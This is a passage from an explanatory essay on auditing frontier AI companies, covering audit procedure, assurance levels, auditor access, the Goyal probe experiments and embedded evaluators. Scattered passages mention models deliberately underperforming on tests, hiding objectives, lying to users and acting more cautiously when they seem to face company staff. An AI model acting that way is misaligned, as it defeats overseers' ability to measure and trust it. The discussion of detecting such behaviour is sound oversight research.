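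Brundage and colleagues still want auditors to do both jobs. If a company claimed only that it had thought about safety before a release, it could easily prove that claim, but the public would learn almost nothing from the proof.

### An audit from start to finish

Imagine that Lakeshore's auditor agrees to examine both compliance and adequacy, which is more than Illinois requires. The work might proceed as follows.

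The auditor and the company agree on which risks, systems and dates the audit will cover. Brundage and colleagues propose covering four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and harms from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. The California and New York laws leave out the last.

To set the scope, the auditor needs an inventory of Lakeshore's models, including unreleased versions, customer-specific versions and internal tools. Without it, the auditor might correctly conclude that the public chatbot is well controlled but never learn about a riskier version that a business partner is trying out. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning a wrong conclusion about a whole company drawn from examining only part of it. They also want auditors to be free to widen the scope if they find something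 worrying.

Next, the auditor turns the framework into a list of verifiable claims. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to do this. Grading each commitment as written takes the least work, but many commitments are vague. If Lakeshore has promised to seek outside feedback on its tests, a single email to a professor might be enough to keep that promise.

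Another way is to break each commitment down into controls, which are specific measures that either exist or don't. In one of their examples, the company wants the written argument for a model's safety to remain accurate after release. The controls include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing the threat model every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The auditor then tests a random sample of the controls. Sampling saves time but can easily miss isolated failures. If 2 of Lakeshore's 40 controls have failed and the auditor tests 10, there is about a 56% chance of missing both.

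The third method is to grade each process on a five-step scale according to how well established it is. For example, a company that has committed to forecasting when its models will reach dangerous thresholds would be on the bottom step if it did little or no forecasting. On the third step, which is often the target, it would follow a fully documented process and use the forecasts in its decisions. With either of the more detailed methods, the company or a firm it hires would usually write the checklist before the audit. A company could turn a demanding commitment into a few easy controls, so an auditor should compare the checklist with the framework.

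Organisation charts, board minutes and published policies show how Lakeshore intends to manage risk. They are easy to share and reveal few secrets, but Homewood and colleagues warn that an auditor who saw only these could miss a gap between policy and practice. Internal test reports, approval emails and request tickets are better evidence of what happened. Automatic system logs are especially useful because staff cannot rewrite them as easily as a memo. For the hacking tests, the auditor would want the date of each run, the exact version of the model, the raw outputs and the name of the person who approved the results.

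The auditor then interviews the people who did the work and asks them to explain it. If the framework allows the safety team to delay a release, the auditor can ask when it last did so. Watching an engineer go through a procedure from start to finish can also reveal steps that are undocumented or routinely skipped.

Employees sometimes tell outsiders about problems they have not raised with senior management, but they may also stay quiet because they fear retaliation, expect to profit from a release or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and clear instructions about what staff may disclose. The auditor should choose the interviewees, because private interviews are less useful if a manager chooses them.

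The auditor reruns some of Lakeshore's tests to check that the company ran them as described. This requires the test materials, the scoring rules, enough computing power and the supporting software that the model used. The results will rarely match exactly. If the model has a 75% chance of breaking into each network and the attempts are independent, it will break into 18 or more of the 20 in about 9% of runs. Lakeshore could therefore cross its own threshold by chance, or repeat an unfavourable test until it got a better result. The auditor should check whether the company decided in advance how many runs to do and which would count.

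To judge adequacy, the auditor also needs tests that the company did not choose. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to decide for themselves how to bring out a model's abilities and what counts as success. They also want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on an auditor's private test questions. An auditor can add distinctive marker text to the questions, which may later help show whether a model was trained on them.

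The auditor must also confirm that the tested model is the one customers use. Changing its instructions, filters or tools can make the same model behave differently, so the auditor needs a record of those settings too.

**To test safeguards**, the auditor attacks the system as a criminal would. It helps to have a version of the model with each safeguard switched off in turn, because this shows which safeguards stop the attacks. The tests also have to cover realistic combinations of requests. A model might refuse to write a complete attack program but produce its parts in five separate conversations, which a filter that examines one conversation at a time would miss.

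A successful attack by the auditor's team proves there is a weakness, but a failed one is harder to interpret because a government's hackers may have more skill, time and money. The audit report should therefore state how long the testers tried and what help they had.

**Security of model weights.** A company can protect its public service but leave its model weights exposed, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. The auditor would ask for a list of every place where Lakeshore stores copies, including customers' data centres, and of everyone who can reach them. Access logs, reports from hired hackers and a live rehearsal of the response to a break-in would show whether the protections work. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier companies.

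**Internal deployment.** Lakeshore's engineers began using the model in September 2028, two months before customers did. The auditor would want to know which employees and AI agents used it, what permissions the agents had and whether the company's monitoring covered them. An internal tool may be able to change code or start training runs, which the public product cannot.

Records of how the company used its chips can reveal models it did not disclose. At the speed in the earlier example, Lakeshore's 20,000 chips can perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in a year. If the records left 5% of this unexplained, the gap would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a model above the EU threshold of 10^25. The auditor could not rule out an undisclosed model above the threshold until Lakeshore had explained enough of the gap to bring the rest below it.

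**Release decisions.** The auditor now reconstructs how Lakeshore decided to release the model on November 1, using the release checklist, minutes, drafts of the risk assessment and any exceptions that managers approved. The auditor can also compare dates. If the company announced the launch date before the safety team had its results, the auditor should find out whether the team could still have stopped the release. To judge adequacy, the auditor also needs to know whether the chief executive saw the score of 15 out of 20, and whether anyone argued that the threshold was too high.

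**Findings and correction.** Lakeshore receives a draft and can correct factual errors or supply missing evidence. Brundage and colleagues want its objections to stay on record and an arbitrator to settle any remaining disputes so that the company cannot delay the audit. The final report states the scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the conclusions and the recommended corrections.

Homewood and colleagues consider whether a company should delay new releases until it has fixed the problems. Even under the most comprehensive of the three approaches they suggest, the company would delay only certain actions, and only until it complied in key areas. This is sensible when the problem is a missing signature, but it makes the choice of key areas important. Lakeshore's high threshold would not delay anything under this rule, because it does not breach the framework.

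### Four levels of assurance

An auditor could go through these steps in three weeks or spend several years on them, and readers of the audit report need to know which. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels are separate from the choice between compliance and adequacy, since an auditor could examine either superficially or in depth.

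| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some internal data from the main systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; interviews in several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
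| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models; training data; relevant internal messages; authority to examine any decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware and visits at short notice, in addition to full access | Nobody has a completely new way to evade detection or has broken well-studied encryption methods | Several million dollars a year |

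Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that Lakeshore's model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This finding would cover only one system, and the auditor might not know if Lakeshore had a more capable model in its laboratory. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call such a limited examination an audit.

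An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor could repeat some of Lakeshore's tests and read its decision records to detect carelessness, selective reporting of good results and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled. A determined company could still hide a training run or a second version of a system.

At AAL-3, the auditor would follow the company's main training runs and releases as they happened and could detect most attempts at concealment. The auditor might conclude that Lakeshore has had no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company, or a government behind it, will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues envision using it, for example, to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

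They recommend that audits of frontier AI start at AAL-1 and that the leading companies soon move to AAL-2. Auditors in Illinois will have to list their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed, which should help readers place each report roughly on this scale.

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, partly because an auditor would have to establish that nothing important is missing. An employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and if this leaves no record, checking documents more carefully will not reveal it. Better records of chip use would help but are difficult to produce reliably. Rewards for employees who report hidden systems might also help.

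High assurance also requires constant monitoring. Auditors could do this by working inside the company with at least the access of ordinary employees, as US regulators do at large banks and nuclear power plants. Automated monitoring would cover more, but someone has to design it, protect it from tampering and keep it from leaking secrets.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, though they marked both dates as uncertain. A law requiring AAL-3 from 2028 would rely on methods that, at the time of that estimate, nobody had shown to work at a frontier company.

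### Black-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and see the outputs, as a customer can, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). White-box access also includes the model's weights, design, training data and activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes an input. Gray-box access lies in between, and might include samples of internal logs or the raw scores, called logits, that a language model gives each possible next word before choosing one.

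The labels "black-box" and "gray-box" can be misleading. Brundage and colleagues classify logits and a model's written reasoning as gray-box information, but include both in AAL-1, which they describe as using black-box access. A list of what the auditor received is more informative.

The level of access matters when a model does badly on a test of a dangerous skill. Suppose Lakeshore's model fails to write working attack code. It may lack the ability, have learned to refuse, or be underperforming on purpose. An auditor may struggle to tell which from the outputs alone. Testing a version without refusal training would help rule out refusal. To investigate deliberate underperformance, the auditor might need to examine the model's activations, or train it further to see whether the skill appears.

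*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in 2025, where teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, and a team with only API access did not. This is good evidence that examining a model's outputs can be insufficient, but it does not show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

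### Can more data make up for less access?

Goyal and colleagues ran experiments to test whether an auditor with limited access could compensate with more queries or computing power. They used small neural networks, called probes, in place of human auditors and trained them to do three audit tasks. For each task, they varied how much of the model a probe could see, how many queries or responses it had, and how large it was. They ran every combination 64 times.

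For the fairness task, they trained 1,650 small classifiers, which are models that sort cases into two categories. A probe had to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. If a lender's model gave one group an average approval score of 0.62 and the other 0.50, the difference would be 0.12. The probes had between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate.

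Data mattered more than access. With moderately large probes, going from the fewest queries to the most reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so an auditor who already has the outputs mainly needs more of them.

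In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to another input. For example, if an auditor asks about a loan applicant whom the model rejects, the lender might report the model's acceptance of a similar applicant. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers and made the false answers hard to spot by taking them from similar inputs on which the model was about equally confident.

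Each probe's result measures how well it separated manipulated responses from honest ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes with access to only the model's final prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, adding the model's raw score raised the result by 0.08, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the prediction.

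Access was therefore decisive, but far from sufficient. Adding up the average gains gives a score of only about 0.69 with every layer visible. That average includes probes with very little data, and those with more data did better, but an auditor should not expect to catch every false answer just by looking inside the model.

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues tested whether a probe could detect lies told by four real language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, the model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. Access to the internal layer nearest the output raised the average score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

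More data nearly made up for the missing access in this case. The probes scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 conversations and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer. The value of access also depended on the model. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, where the probes already performed quite well using its text. A law that required the same level of access for every model could therefore require too much from one company and too little from another.

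With the most data and full access, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on new kinds. In one of the new settings, models changed their usual answer when a question touched on possible harm, and the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data often made performance on new lies worse, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the training examples. A lie detector that works well in a developer's demonstration may therefore fail on other, more important kinds of lies.

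These experiments are very different from an audit of a company like Lakeshore. The classifiers took five numbers as input and had three small internal layers, whereas a frontier model handles text, writes programs and uses tools. The language models were much closer to real products, but Goyal and colleagues tested them for only one kind of problem, using an existing set of conversations.

The simulated auditors also had an advantage that real ones lack. Goyal and colleagues knew the right answers and could train the probes on thousands of labelled examples, but Lakeshore's auditor would have no comparable set of companies labelled by whether they lied. Many of the charts also show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor would not know which of 64 attempts was the best. However, unlike a real auditor, the probes could not interview an engineer, read a log or change their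 questions after a suspicious answer. A better method might have achieved more with the same access.

The exact numbers are therefore of little use for writing a law, but the finding that the access an auditor needs depends on the task is more useful. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and developers could negotiate over access, data and computing power together, so that a company unwilling to share a model's internals might offer more queries instead. This could work for measuring how a model treats different groups. More queries would be a poor substitute if the auditor suspected the company of supplying false answers, because in the manipulation task no number of queries could replace access to more than the model's final prediction.

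An auditor checking compliance may not need access to the model's weights. Records and witnesses would be the main evidence of whether Lakeshore tested its model before release. Deep technical access becomes more important when the auditor has to judge whether the tests were good enough, or whether the model was concealing what it could do.

### Why developers want limits, and how auditors could work within them

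Developers have reason to be cautious about giving auditors access, because their training methods are valuable and an auditor who works for several competitors could pass ideas between them, even by accident. Ordinary API access already carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used it to work out features of a model's design, extract training data and train imitations.

Security is a more serious concern. A file describing the weaknesses in Lakeshore's defences would be very useful to a thief, and every additional person or computer that holds it is another chance to steal it. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. This shows the danger exists, but it is weak evidence about auditors in particular, since companies also share data with many other outsiders.

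Privacy law may prevent a developer from handing over users' conversations or some training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information. An auditor could often avoid these problems by examining a sample with the names removed or assigning the work to someone permitted to see the material.

Other industries have dealt with similar problems. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", whose members can see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. An AI auditor could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, on a computer that the developer supplies and monitors. The developer could vet auditors as it vets its own staff and record every file they open. It could also divide the most sensitive material among several people, so that none sees enough to reproduce a model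 or plan a theft.

But if Lakeshore could monitor the auditor's tests, it could prepare the model for them next time or find out which employees had spoken to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that protect the developer's secrets without letting it observe or influence the tests.

Some technical methods could reduce the need for trust on both sides. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that uses protected areas of a chip to hide the model from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. So far they have tried it only on small models that are not in commercial use. A developer might also use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, to show that a model has a certain property without showing anyone the weights. Such proofs still take too much computation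 to be practical for large models.

The cautious arrangements are available now and suit most of the evidence in a compliance audit, such as minutes, test records and interviews. They are less convincing for model weights, because a single leak could be irreversible. For most purposes, an auditor could run approved analyses on the developer's machines and take away only the results, but would have to trust that the machines were running the right model.

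Developers already accept some outside scrutiny of sensitive systems. Homewood and colleagues point out that Anthropic holds an external certificate for its information security and that OpenAI has committed to third-party audits of its security controls. These examples make it hard to argue that no outsider can safely examine a frontier company, though a developer could much more easily object to giving a particular auditor a particular file.

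A developer that decides such disputes alone can keep an auditor away from the most embarrassing evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved. Brundage and colleagues propose that an independent mediator settle disputes quickly. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they would have the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can when a client withholds records. Lakeshore could then keep its access logs private, but it could not expect the auditor to report that its weights were secure.

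## Who would carry out the audits, and what would keep them independent?

Lakeshore must find an auditor before it can settle the terms of access, and the market for auditors is very new. According to Mondaq, California is the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, so the earlier Illinois Act apparently has no licensing scheme or list of approved auditors. Lakeshore would have to judge for itself who is competent and independent.

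### The candidates

The organisations that know frontier models best are small. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* describes a handful of groups, mostly non-profits, that drew little attention until recently. METR tests what models can do and reviews developers' risk assessments. Six of its employees are working inside Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and OpenAI plans to have it carry out two assessments there as well. Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers, is placing a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for analysing model behaviour, was due to begin a six-week pilot at OpenAI in early December 2026.

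These groups are good at designing tests and interpreting a model's behaviour. They have less experience of routine audit work, such as sampling 40 release approvals and tracing each to a dated test record. They are also short-staffed. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

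Government institutes have also tested frontier models. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the outside testers it had worked with. Neither institute depends on fees from developers, and a government can give its own staff access to secret information about threats. But Illinois expects the developer to hire its auditor, and neither institute works for hire. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, and the US institute belongs to an administration whose president has praised AI companies for "tremendous self-policing".

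Accounting and certification firms have many employees who know how to sample records, test internal controls and issue an audit opinion, but few who could tell whether a test of an AI model's hacking ability was too easy. California makes it relatively easy for accounting firms to enter the field, because those that are licensed and in good standing automatically satisfy some of its independence and reporting rules for AI auditors.

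Consultancies are entering the field too. Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. A large consultancy can hire quickly, but it may earn money by installing AI models for other clients. If much of that money came from installing the audited company's models, a damaging audit report could reduce the consultancy's sales.

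Specialists can cover individual risks. OpenAI's 2025 list included the security firm Pattern Labs. Anthropic works with SecureBio, which concentrates on biological threats. Neither would be an obvious choice to audit a whole company, but a larger auditor could hire them for part of the work. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House of Representatives, would allow a licensed verification organisation to subcontract such work. The organisation would remain responsible for the whole assessment, and its subcontractors would have to follow the same conflict-of-interest rules.

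AVERI, which led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, promotes standards for the field. People from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the certification company UL Solutions helped write the proposal, and all four organisations could gain work if audits became common. People who have tried to assess frontier AI developers are well placed to judge what auditors need, but they shouldn't have the final say on the standards for their own work.

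### Is there enough capacity for Illinois?

Nobody yet knows how many developers Illinois will cover. If it covers ten, and each compliance audit takes five people three months, the audits would take 150 person-months, or about 13 people working for a year. A big accounting firm could supply that many people, although it would need to bring in technical experts. The audits could also be spread over 2028.

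Adequacy assessments would need far more specialists. Keeping a team of six at each of the ten companies all year would take 60 people who understand frontier models well. Even six may be too few. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role in the development team, or nobody can audit the roles it doesn't cover.

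Independence rules make the shortage worse, since many people who know how developers train frontier models learned it by working for one. California bars auditors from reviewing their own earlier work. That could be a problem for Apollo Research, which has stress-tested OpenAI's methods for preventing models from scheming against people. If Apollo had recommended changes to those methods, it would be a poor choice to audit the revised versions.

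There therefore seem to be enough auditors for the compliance audits that Illinois requires, but not for deep adequacy assessments of every large developer by January 2028. In Illinois, uneven quality is a more likely problem than a shortage. A developer could hire a firm with impressive accounting credentials and one outside AI expert, and the firm's report might look much like one from a far stronger team.

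### The trouble with paying your own auditor

Suppose Lakeshore pays its auditor $1 million a year and usually keeps an auditor for five years. In the first year, the auditor finds that the safety team skipped some tests before a release. A harsh report could cost the auditor $4 million in future fees. Even without a bribe or threat from Lakeshore, the auditor might therefore test a smaller sample, accept a weak explanation or call a serious lapse a minor deviation, and may sincerely believe that each decision was reasonable.

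The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen is at least as much evidence against relying on auditors' reputations as for it. Supporters of private auditing often reply that auditors have reputations to protect, and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came to light. But Andersen approved the books despite its valuable reputation, and it was punished only after investors had lost their money.

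Refusing payment removes only part of the problem, because evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face break-in, but they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. A compulsory audit would ease this pressure because the developer could not respond to a critical report by skipping the next year's audit, though it could still choose another auditor.

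The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Many factories there had to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's environmental regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups, and factories in one group continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

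For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the technicians'.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors reported about 7% of factories as over the limit, while repeat measurements put the true share at about 59%. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The factories they audited also reduced their emissions modestly, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which suggests that honest reports led some factories to clean up.

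The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses, pays and checks them. But it changed all three at once, so it can't show whether random assignment or repeat measurements would have worked without the other.

Some features of the Gujarat scheme would be hard to copy for AI. A technician can measure the same pollutant from a chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit. A second AI auditor could rerun a hacking test or recheck a sample of approval records, but has no comparable limit for judging whether a safeguard is adequate. The reform is therefore easier to apply to compliance audits than to adequacy assessments. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and a competitive market of interchangeable auditors. With ten developers and a few qualified auditors, a lottery might have only two or three auditors to draw from.

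AI evaluators may also be more reliable than the auditors in Gujarat were. METR and Transluce are non-profits whose influence depends on people believing their reports. But an audit requirement would attract firms with different motives, and developers could choose them instead.

### Which rules would help?

US laws and bills already contain several protections for auditors' independence. Most deal with obvious conflicts of interest but leave the developer to choose and pay its auditor.

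| Protection | Where it appears | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of conflicts | Illinois Act; FRONTIER Act (bill) | The auditor may have the conflict anyway |
| Ban on financial interests | FRONTIER Act, in both directions; California's AB 1405, if the interest would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity | The auditor still wants to keep the client |
| Fees that do not depend on results | FRONTIER Act | The developer can hire someone else next year |
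| Cooling-off period | AB 1405, 12 months for people who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit | An auditor may hope for a job at the company later |
| Registration | AB 1405, compulsory from January 2029 | A registered auditor may still do poor work |
| Licensing or official designation | FRONTIER Act for verification organisations; California's SB 813, voluntary | Officials must be able to judge technical competence |
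| Random assignment | The Gujarat experiment | Few qualified AI auditors to choose from |
| Pooled funding | The Gujarat experiment | Someone must set the fees and manage the pool |
| Supervisor of auditors | US financial auditing; Brundage and colleagues propose one for AI | The supervisor needs the same scarce experts |

California's registration scheme requires an auditor to describe its services, list its certifications and the California laws under which it conducts audits, and submit a standard operating procedure based on recognised standards. A registered auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the Attorney General. These rules should deter outright fraud, but a firm could complete the paperwork without ever having tested a frontier model.

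The state's voluntary tier, for designated independent verification organizations, is more demanding. Applicants must show that they can assess AI risks and choose suitable methods, and must later report each year on matters such as their funding. SB 813 also makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm caused by a model. This encourages developers to seek an audit, but also to look for an auditor who is likely to be lenient.

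Licensing under the FRONTIER Act would examine the quality of the work more closely. An applicant would submit a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a licence if the organisation lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or relied on obsolete methods. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

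The bill is less strict about who may do the simpler compliance audits. Those auditors would need demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, but they wouldn't need a licence. Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of how the state could license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act all leave the choice of auditor to the developer. A workable compromise might be to choose the auditor by lottery from qualified firms that have no conflict of interest with the developer, while letting the developer object to particular people on security grounds. Even with only three firms in the lottery, an auditor couldn't secure the next year's work by being lenient.

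Pooled funding would be easier to arrange. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running its scheme, and lawmakers could collect audit fees in the same way. If ten audits cost $1 million each and the developers shared the bill equally, each would pay less than 0.2% of its revenue, given the Act's revenue test. The fee would have to be high enough to pay for careful work, since an auditor on a low fixed fee has an incentive to do as little as possible.

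Brundage and colleagues put more emphasis on supervising the auditors. They propose a non-profit for AI modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The non-profit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could also repeat a sample of each auditor's work, as the technicians did in Gujarat. They also call for standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and for cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditing and the AI industry.

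Audit quality is likely to be uneven in Illinois, and a body that supervised auditors would do the most to correct this. Without one, the public will see only each auditor's account of its own methods. No such body exists for AI. As a first step, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent checks on audit quality. If the companies provided most of the money, the people checking the audits would, like the auditors, depend financially on the companies being audited.

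### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun placing evaluators inside their offices. Amodei proposed this in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access" at his company.

In *An update on independent evaluators*, dated October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that a team of six METR employees had begun working in its offices, on company equipment and with access to its internal tools. It was also in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess.

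OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for problems such as deception.

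Goodfire's work looks more like consulting. The company will help debug and align models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. This may well make OpenAI's models safer, but under a rule like California's ban on reviewing one's own work, Goodfire could not later audit the training runs it had helped to fix. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

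Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will publish its access requests and whether they were granted. If the two organizations disagree, Transluce can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

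Transluce itself says this access isn't comparable to an employee's. The arrangements are particularly weak on conversations with staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

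OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. This fairly describes a pilot, but it is not what Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which no law required, but considers the promise unfulfilled.

Employees may be reluctant to speak even to evaluators they are allowed to meet. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, an employee who saw these dismissals would have good reason to be careful, and an evaluator could miss a problem that isn't recorded in any log.

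Working inside a company for a long time creates a different risk. Chiodo worries that evaluators who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Evaluators may start to share the company's view of what counts as a serious problem, even if nobody pressures them.

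Chiodo also argues that auditors primarily need access to people, because even a million documents can be useless. That access would make it difficult to keep auditors socially distant. Goyal and colleagues describe the choice as one between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access.

Companies could combine the two. An embedded team could gather evidence, and people who had never worked at the company could review the team's conclusions. Evaluators could also move to a different company every few years. US law already requires the partner in charge of a listed company's financial audit to change after five years. But there are few evaluators, and rotation would take up a lot of their time because each new team would need months to learn how the company works.

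METR has at least shown that an auditor with deep access can still disagree with the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought the company's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. This is encouraging, but the review came from a separate project that began well before the embedded programme, and the effects of working inside a company may take years to appear.

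Embedded evaluators may also affect the behaviour they are measuring. In August 2026, Transluce found that models behaved slightly differently depending on who the user appeared to be, and tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. An evaluator using the company's own accounts and tools might look like an employee, and so see more cautious behaviour than a customer would.

### Who controls what the public reads?

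Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But on October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as October 5. One person said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have softened by October 8.

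Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text, but did redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions.

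Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators would matter a lot if auditing grew. Most auditors would be new to the company at first, including any accounting firm that entered the market because of Illinois. If the developer could approve auditors' reports until it trusted them, the auditors would have a reason to earn that trust by being agreeable.

The companies have real worries about secrets reaching competitors, and they have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work. Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If this applied to whole organisations, METR could not assess both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the small supply of evaluators would shrink further. Using separate teams that don't share information would reduce capacity less, though companies would have to trust the teams to keep their work separate.

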